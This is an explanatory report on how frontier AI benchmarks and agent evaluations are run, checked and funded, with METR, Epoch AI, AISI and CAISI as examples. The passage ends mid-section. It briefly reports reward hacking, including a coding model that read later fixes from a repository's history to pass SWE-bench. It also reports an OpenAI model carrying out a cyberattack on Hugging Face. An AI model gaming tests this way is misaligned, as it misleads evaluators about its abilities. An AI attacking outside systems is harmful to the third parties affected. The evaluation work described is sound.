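# Why the testing of frontier AI lags behind its capabilities, and what reproducible reporting would require

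## What does it take to produce one benchmark score?

AI evaluation tests what AI models can do and how they behave. The most common kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Buyers and investors use the scores to compare products. Governments and safety researchers use similar tests to judge how fast the field is moving and whether a model could do something dangerous, such as attack a computer network.

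Producing a benchmark score takes a good deal of work that the published number, usually a single percentage, does not show. The amount of work depends mainly on the kind of task.

### Answering questions and doing jobs

Question-and-answer benchmarks are the simpler kind. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Software called a harness sends the questions to the model, records its replies, extracts the letter chosen in each one and compares it with the answer key.

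Even here, the person running the test has to make choices. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond. Each worded the instructions differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. When Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the average score varied between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, a spread of that size could be due to chance.

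An agent benchmark gives the model a job instead of a question. In SWE-bench Verified, the job is to fix a real bug in a software project, and the harness grades the fix by running a suite of tests on the new code. The model cannot do this in one written reply, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and a working loop. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model then selects its next action. It also needs a working copy of the computer system that the task assumes, with the right files and programs on it.

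Any of this can change the score or fail. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its own infrastructure. When neither an answer key nor a test suite can determine whether work is correct, evaluators need human graders or a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's answers.

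### One agent evaluation from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit with a staff of 30 in Berkeley, California, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It is best known for measuring the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a statistical fit predicts that the model will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length refers to human working time, and a model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

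The work starts with assembling a set of tasks, before any new model arrives. METR's tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. The set has to include tasks the model will solve and tasks it will fail because, as Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR can only bracket a model's ability between the two.

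Each task also needs a human baseline, the measured time or success of skilled people on the same work. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) After METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Tasks also need upkeep. In expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised another 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

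Next, the evaluator connects to the model. Evaluators seldom have a frontier model on their own machines, so they send text to it through an API, an interface that the developer or a hosting company provides. For a model that is not yet public, METR has to set up access controls and work out how an unfamiliar interface behaves. For an open model, which many companies may host, METR has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the data, since some of its tasks are private. Evaluators keep tasks private to avoid contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data.

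The choice of host can greatly change a model's score. In Epoch AI's trials, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, as The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned error messages or cut-off replies, and Epoch counted errors as wrong answers in this trial.

METR then tries the model on a small development set of tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold, which may be a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Evaluators call this elicitation. They do it on separate tasks because tuning the setup on the scored tasks would inflate the score.

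The actual measurement uses a larger test set. METR launches six independent runs for each task, each run being one attempt by one model in one setup. METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, which fits the older suite of 170 tasks (6 × 170 = 1,020). Six runs on all 228 current tasks would total 1,368. METR repeats each task because a model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent solved about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

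Every run has a time limit and a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model may read and produce before the harness stops it. If the budget is too small, the model fails tasks that it could have finished. This happens even on multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and had to drop the hosts that allowed fewer. A score is therefore one point on a capability curve, which plots a model's score against its token budget. METR checks after the runs whether the budget was large enough.

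The runs should take about a day, but in practice the software that runs the tasks breaks down or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart.

Somebody then has to check the transcript of each run, which records the model's output and actions, because some successes may not be real. According to The Decoder, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, but a developer then noticed that the test environment contained the project's full version history, including later fixes, where the model had read the solutions. METR uses keyword searches, language models and human reading to look for such reward hacks, in which a model gets credit without doing the task. Several people then review the suspect runs and change the scores where necessary.

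The last step is to turn the marks into a score. On most benchmarks the score is an average over tasks and runs, though the number of runs differs between companies and releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3 and OpenAI averaged four for o3-mini. Some scores follow a different rule. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 62.5% of the questions in one benchmark correctly on all five attempts, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Under this stricter rule, a model with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would score only 59% (0.9 to the fifth power), compared with 90% as an average.

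METR fits a curve instead of taking an average. For a task that takes a person a time t, the probability of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Suppose, to take invented values, that h is two hours and β is 1. The model's chance of success reaches 80% on tasks of 30 minutes, so that its 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

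The process takes at least one to two weeks from first access to published estimate, and it also requires computing and staff time.

### Checking someone else's score

An outsider who doubts a score can repeat some or all of this work. The easiest check is to recompute the score from published outputs. This requires instance-level data, which record each task, answer and mark behind the overall score. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve than METR's. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes turned out to be hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Advancing from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recomputing can expose a doubtful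 assumption, such as that every tenfold increase is equally hard, or a mistake, such as the one METR corrected in its own analysis in March 2026. It can't show whether the model would do as well a second time.

To check a benchmark score, someone has to re-run the test with the same model and setup. When Epoch AI did this with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the results varied by about as much as when it changed the prompt and temperature. The model also has to still be available. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

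Replicating goes further and repeats the test with an independent implementation. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs with its own setup, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Such a gap seems to be unusual, since Epoch's wider comparison of models from 2023 to 2025 found that most developers' own GPQA scores agreed closely with its results.

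METR has come close to replicating its own work. When it moved from Vivaria, its in-house software, to a public alternative, it ran the same five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within METR's margins of error, partly because those margins are wide.

### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves, which is called first-party evaluation. They can use their own benchmarks, other people's, or both. For the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI used an internal test of professional projects and several outside benchmarks. It reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one of the outside benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam. But IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had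 excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone independent of the developer, though some testers are more independent than others. According to The Indian Express, METR is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and takes no money from the large AI companies, but accepts free computing credits from them. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis build benchmarks and publish rankings as a business. Academics design many of the benchmarks and examine other people's methods, as Fithian did.

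The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect, a free and open-source software framework for running evaluations. METR adopted Inspect in place of Vivaria, and Epoch AI runs its benchmarks on it too, so two of the best-known independent evaluators now rely on software that a government body maintains.

### What it means for testing to lag

Producing a benchmark score relies on tasks, software, computing power, graders, access to the models, and shared records of results. Together, these make up the evaluation infrastructure, which lags when models change faster than evaluators can update it.

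A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that its scores no longer separate them or put an upper limit on their ability. GPQA is already saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared its whole approach obsolete, meaning the use of text-only problems that are easy to grade and take an expert at most several hours. Agent tests are approaching saturation too. METR marks its own estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and in November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

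Results can also arrive late. METR had a time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the model was released. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and its estimate followed on 4 February 2026. In mid-2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It gave limited capacity as the reason.

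Outsiders cannot check some results. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore cannot recompute the findings, let alone replicate them.

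## How much is spent on testing models compared with building them?

METR said it had not measured several recent models because its capacity was limited. Capacity mostly means staff and computing, and independent evaluators have far less of both than developers do. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing alone, while METR spent $8.2 million in total, including salaries. The comparison is imperfect because developers also test their own models and don't publish what that costs.

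### What developers spend

The estimate for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training computing that year and $1.8 billion for inference, which means running finished models for users. They also listed $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI spreads over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which brought the actual research bill to $2 billion. It did not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so it combined them into a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D). These figures are approximate because the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

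Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released. Epoch estimates the cost of a run from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. For GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, between 90 and 165 days, and between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Near the middle of those ranges, a run using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $346 million (60,000 × 120 × 24 × $2). The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other work that leads up to a final run.

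The pattern is similar at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those costs with estimates of what it cost to train the models each company had released. Final training runs took roughly $32 million of MiniMax's $141 million (22.6%) and $27 million of Z.ai's $216 million (12.3%). The estimates are very uncertain, and a single MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere between $5 million and $51 million to train.

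OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That sum includes the cost of serving around a billion users. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference. If the same split held in 2026, R&D would take about $25 billion.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to the company prospectus cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

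None of these breakdowns has a line for testing. Developers presumably count the cost of their own staff's evaluations as R&D. Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing as a single shared resource, and it doesn't disclose how it decides the split between uses.

### What governments and independent testers spend

Britain has the best-funded public body for which figures are available. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports funding of £66 million per financial year and employs more than 100 technical staff. DSIT had planned to hold the institute's allocation at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) records that the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, but does not say what period it covers.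 Spread evenly over those four years, the extra money would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

Besides testing models, AISI's budget pays for research on safeguards and on ways to keep AI systems under human control, and for grants to outside researchers. But the budget understates AISI's resources, because AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

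The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some accounts say $15 million because they include half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years from a federal technology fund, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. The centre recently changed its name to CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for "Super Intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, which would make the British budget about $80 million.

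The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update* slides). A separate bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing that it needs closer to $100 million.

The most detailed estimate of that need comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It estimated how many people CAISI would need for each task the administration has assigned to it, at about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads. A limited centre that could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards would need $26 million a year, and one equipped for every task would need $84 million. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million is for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million is for running evaluations and following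 other countries' work. Together, these two items come to more than twice CAISI's current funding.

The think tank is campaigning for a larger budget, and the people it consulted at evaluation organisations may well favour one too. Still, its higher figure is close to what Britain already spends.

Most of the $84 million would pay for people. The Institute for Progress set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million. Anthropic's largest expense, by contrast, is computing. An evaluator that relies on skilled staff has to hire from the same small pool as the developers. CAISI's present budget would pay for fewer than 30 people at $350,000 each, even if it bought nothing else.

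Independent testers work with similar or smaller sums. METR's 2024 tax return, reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, its share of a joint project with RAND, a research institute. METR has probably grown since then, so it may now spend much more than it did in 2024.

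Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 and $600,000 for computing in July. The October grant is by far the largest listed in Epoch's *Funders*, and Coefficient Giving has supplied more than nine-tenths of the donations that Epoch lists with amounts. Much of this money pays for research on chips, data centres and AI trends, and benchmarking is only one part of the work.

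Less is public about Apollo Research, which develops tests of whether models are safe and behave as intended. *Apollo Research general support*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records a $2.2 million grant made some time after an earlier one in June 2023. University groups and commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis would add an unknown amount to the total for independent testing.

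### What the ratios can and cannot show

CAISI's regular funding has stayed the same for three years while OpenAI's computing bill has multiplied.

| Year | OpenAI's computing | CAISI's appropriation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $7 billion | $10 million | 1 to 700 |
| 2025 | about $17 billion | $10 million | 1 to 1,700 |
| 2026 | about $50 billion | $10 million | 1 to 5,000 |

The 2025 figure is simply a third of the 2026 one. The years also don't quite match, because American fiscal years begin in October. Adding the loan would change the last ratio to about 1 to 3,300. Either way, the gap has grown several-fold in two years, and all of the change comes from OpenAI's side of the ratio.

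The ratio depends heavily on what is compared. If OpenAI's R&D takes half of the $50 billion, the fully equipped CAISI that the Institute for Progress wants would cost $1 for every $300 of that R&D spending. METR's spending in 2024 was about a sixtieth of what OpenAI's final training runs cost that year. A public testing body has to deal with every developer, so its budget could also be compared with their combined spending, which would make the gap look larger. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 28% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated for five leading developers together.

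A bigger problem is that some testing doesn't appear in any budget. As an illustration, if OpenAI had used 1% of its 2024 R&D computing to evaluate models, that would have been $50 million, six times METR's entire spending. The true share is unknown and could be much higher or lower, so nobody can say how much the industry as a whole spends on testing.

Independent evaluators' budgets also leave out some of the resources they use. METR, for example, gets free tokens from AI companies. If it had to pay list price for them, it would need a larger budget or have to do less testing, though supplying the tokens probably costs the companies much less than list price.

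A test can also cost much less than the model it tests. A developer pays for many experiments that fail, whereas an evaluator needs only the finished model. Tripling development spending doesn't necessarily triple the number of tasks needed to measure a model. So the ratio of testing to development spending can't show on its own whether testing has enough funding, even if it were 1 to 50 instead of 1 to 5,000.

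Better evidence comes from work that evaluators want to do but can't. One example is METR's backlog of unmeasured models. Another is the difference between Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published when it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published when it released its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. AISI has more than three times as many staff, but money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since AISI also seems to have more influence within its government.

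### Why testing may attract too little money

Published test results are what economists call a public good, because one person's use of them leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Once METR publishes a time horizon, any bank, ministry or AI developer can use it for free. Suppose a test costs $1 million and the result would be worth $20,000 to each of 1,000 companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single company would pay $1 million for something worth $20,000 to it. Each would rather wait for someone else to pay, so the test doesn't happen unless a donor or government funds it.

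METR's accounts look like those of an organisation that produces a public good. In 2024, 99.7% of its income came from contributions and none came from selling services. The Institute for Progress argues that a government team should likewise "produce answers the market won't".

There is a market for some kinds of testing, however. When Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, it cited quickly growing market demand for its safety research and evaluations. Epoch AI lists 2025 model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI among its engagements, and it worked with OpenAI on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These customers build the models that need testing, so they can decide which tests to commission and, unless the contract prevents it, might also decide what the public sees. Epoch says it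 prioritizes work it can publish and cares about full editorial independence over the results.

METR refuses such payments and no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This protects its independence but rules out some of the people most able to pay. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to employee donations within limits. In the same post, Barnes wrote that growing the team was the main constraint on METR's work and that fundraising limited hiring to some degree, especially given how fast pay was rising at AI companies. Government has the same difficulty, according to Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official. He told the House hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

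Developers have money, but a weaker reason to spend it on the kind of testing that outsiders need. A high score helps sell a model at release. A sound score, based on many runs and reported with honest margins of error, costs more to produce and may look less impressive, and few customers can tell the difference. Most of the developers' GPQA scores held up when Epoch checked them, so the incentive probably has less effect on the accuracy of scores than on which benchmarks a company reports and how hard it tries to make comparisons with rivals fair.

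Testing also takes up chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the computing available to it. According to Tom's Hardware, it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. Research takes up chips in the same way, yet Anthropic spends more on training, research and internal use than on serving customers. Developers will evidently give up revenue today for work they expect to make their next model better.

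Testing does help developers improve their next model, which is the main reason to doubt that all kinds of testing are underfunded. Most R&D computing goes to work other than final training runs. Much of that work is experiments, which are useless unless someone can measure whether the new idea worked. A developer that relied on a misleading test could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the wrong final run. The Institute for Progress accepts that industry "already excels at general capability evaluations", so it assigns few staff to them in either of its budgets for CAISI. It still wants government to run some of these tests as an independent check.

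The shortage is therefore more likely to affect results that outsiders can see and compare. To guide training, a developer needs to know whether one version of its model is better than another, but it doesn't need a fair comparison with a competitor's model. It also has good reasons to keep its best tests private, because publishing them would help competitors and risk contamination.

The commercial reason for careful training applies only weakly to tests for dangerous abilities, because knowing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does little to make it more useful to customers. Developers have other reasons to run these tests, including their reputations and the fear of an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also asked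 policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That request fits the public-good argument, since a company can value independent testing and still prefer that taxpayers fund it.

Publicly funded test results aren't always published. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, although two people familiar with its work said that the testing continued. While the assessments remain unpublished, a larger budget could help officials who see the findings, but it would give outside researchers nothing to check.

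## Why does running an evaluation cost so much, and what is lost when it is done cheaply?

Besides paying its staff, an evaluator pays for every attempt a model makes at a task. On a question-and-answer benchmark, an attempt is cheap because the model reads one question and writes one reply, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to do a job. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a record of what has happened so far, so the model rereads much of the same text. Developers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

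### What the bills come to

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), a Hugging Face article by an AI evaluation group called the EvalEval Coalition, reports what many well-known benchmarks cost to run. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that compares agents under common conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 single-task runs.

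The average cost is less than $2 per run, but a benchmark has many tasks and some models cost far more than others. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses HAL's records to calculate the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark once.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | serve airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
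| USACO | solve programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduce results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | write scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | answer questions using web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fix bugs in software projects | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | use live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

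The median costs of testing one agent on all seven benchmarks add up to about $800. Costs vary widely within a benchmark because of the model's price and the scaffold's design. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a single task cost from $0.08 to $32. The team did not test Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

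Benchmarks that imitate research cost more. *PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in API fees, or $8,000 for all 20. A model then grades the work against 8,316 requirements, which costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Renting a graphics chip for every attempt, at $1.50 an hour, adds about $360. The total is about $9,680, close to the Hugging Face article's figure of about $9,500.

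The choice of judge affects the cost almost as much as the choice of agent. The $66 is for grading with o3-mini, a small model. Grading with o1 would have cost $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice the cost of the attempts. In OpenAI's trials, o1 matched human graders' marks hardly any better than o3-mini did.

*MLE-bench* (2024), also from OpenAI, tests agents on 75 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one graphics chip for each. One pass through all 75 takes 1,800 chip-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. Each pass with o1-preview also used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which brought the total to about $5,500.

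Most of these costs cover only one attempt at each task. A reliable score requires repeated attempts, and the cost rises in proportion. With eight attempts per task, HAL's cost would rise from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of scoring a single agent on PaperBench would rise from $9,500 to $76,000. According to the Hugging Face article, HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

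Staff time adds to the cost. Before HAL, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week. The Institute for Progress assumed that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, or about $6,700 a week, which is more than HAL's most expensive run of any benchmark. Running a benchmark's tasks one after another could take weeks more, but HAL's software cuts this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. Agents that can run commands and browse the web also need secure isolation, and HAL has to support three kinds of test environment because benchmarks differ in how much isolation they require.

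Mistakes also raise the cost. Kapoor and colleagues paid to test one scaffold on TAU-bench, then had to discard the results when they discovered that the scaffold's instructions contained examples from the benchmark.

### Higher bills, similar scores

Much of this spending does not improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. The most expensive run was more accurate than every cheaper option on only one of HAL's nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also compared higher and lower settings for how much a model reasons before it acts. The higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons.

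An evaluator could save a lot by dropping the setups that add nothing, but it's hard to know in advance which ones those are. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so testing with only one scaffold would have put one company's models at an unfair disadvantage. One general-purpose scaffold for several benchmarks saves engineering work and was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, but specialised scaffolds scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard.

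Cutting hardware is sometimes an easier way to save money. When OpenAI's researchers tested a GPT-4o agent on MLE-bench, it won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no graphics chip, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. They looked through several of the two-chip runs and found no attempt to use the second chip. The $2,700 of chip time did not measurably improve that agent's results, though a stronger agent might make better use of it.

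Leaving out part of a task is riskier. OpenAI offers a cheaper version of PaperBench that checks only whether the agent has written the right code, without running it. This cuts the cost to about $4,200, including grading. It also changes what the test measures, since o1 scored 43% on the cheaper version and 24% on the full one.

### Running fewer tasks

An evaluator can keep the tasks the same but run fewer of them. This works well for question-and-answer benchmarks. HELM, a large collection of tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to the Hugging Face article, Perlitz and colleagues later found that they could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. *tinyBenchmarks* reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated a model's full score with an error of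 about 2%.

Such large cuts are possible because many questions add almost nothing. If every model answers a question correctly, or none does, it can't help to rank them. Item response theory, the standard mathematics of exam design, makes this precise. In its simplest form, the information that a question gives about a test-taker's ability is

I = p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The information is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and drops to 0.09 when p is 90%. One question of medium difficulty is therefore worth nearly three easy ones. Many questions are also near-duplicates for this purpose, because the same models get them right, and a researcher with enough past results can keep one and drop the rest.

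Ndzomga tested whether the same idea works for agents, using results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The rule was simple: keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. On SWE-bench Verified Mini this left 21 of 50 tasks, and on USACO 93 of 307. Across seven benchmarks the number of tasks fell by 44% to 70%, or roughly 2 to 3.5 times, as the Hugging Face article rounds it. (The eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks of medium difficulty, too few for the method to work.)

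Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink partly because they are already small. A 140-fold cut reduces 14,000 questions to 100 but would leave nothing of a 50-task benchmark. Agent tasks also seem to overlap less. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between results on two tasks from the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so an agent's success on one task poorly predicted its success on another. Tasks chosen using results from old scaffolds also may not suit a new scaffold.

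The shortened benchmarks still ranked agents well, with an average correlation of about 0.94 between the short and full rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. They predicted the actual scores less reliably. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the short version accounted for 90% of the variation in full scores when past results from similar agents were available, but 65% when the agent used a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks.

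A ranking may be enough for a leaderboard, but safety testers often need to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 30 that no earlier agent could do. Two new agents each solve all the easy tasks and 36 of the medium ones, but one of them also solves 15 of the hardest. Their full scores are 66% and 81%. On the medium tasks alone, both score 90%, which hides the better agent's ability to solve tasks that no earlier agent could.

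The savings also take time to arrive, because evaluators must run five to ten agents on the full benchmark before the selection of tasks is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. A sudden jump in capability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and evaluators then have to run the full benchmark again. Rapid progress therefore ends the savings soonest at the frontier. For benchmarks in which the agent trains models, such as MLE-bench, the Hugging Face article found no general way to reduce the benchmark's size. Sharing detailed results would save money on every kind of benchmark, because evaluators often pay to repeat runs that others have already done.

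### Stopping the model sooner

The other obvious way to save money is to use a smaller token budget. In mid-2026 Britain's AISI published a large study of what evaluations miss when the budget is small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the findings, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) explains most of the experiments.

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. AISI added results from two of its own hacking tests. One is a suite of 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones,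 is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

All six models used the same simple scaffold and had budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the benchmarks' usual settings. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit an answer and then keep trying, up to 999 times. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half only confirmation that the answer had been saved. With five attempts per task in each condition, there were 23,880 runs (398 tasks × 6 models × 2 conditions × 5), more than Kapoor and colleagues paid for.

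For each run, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then:

S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

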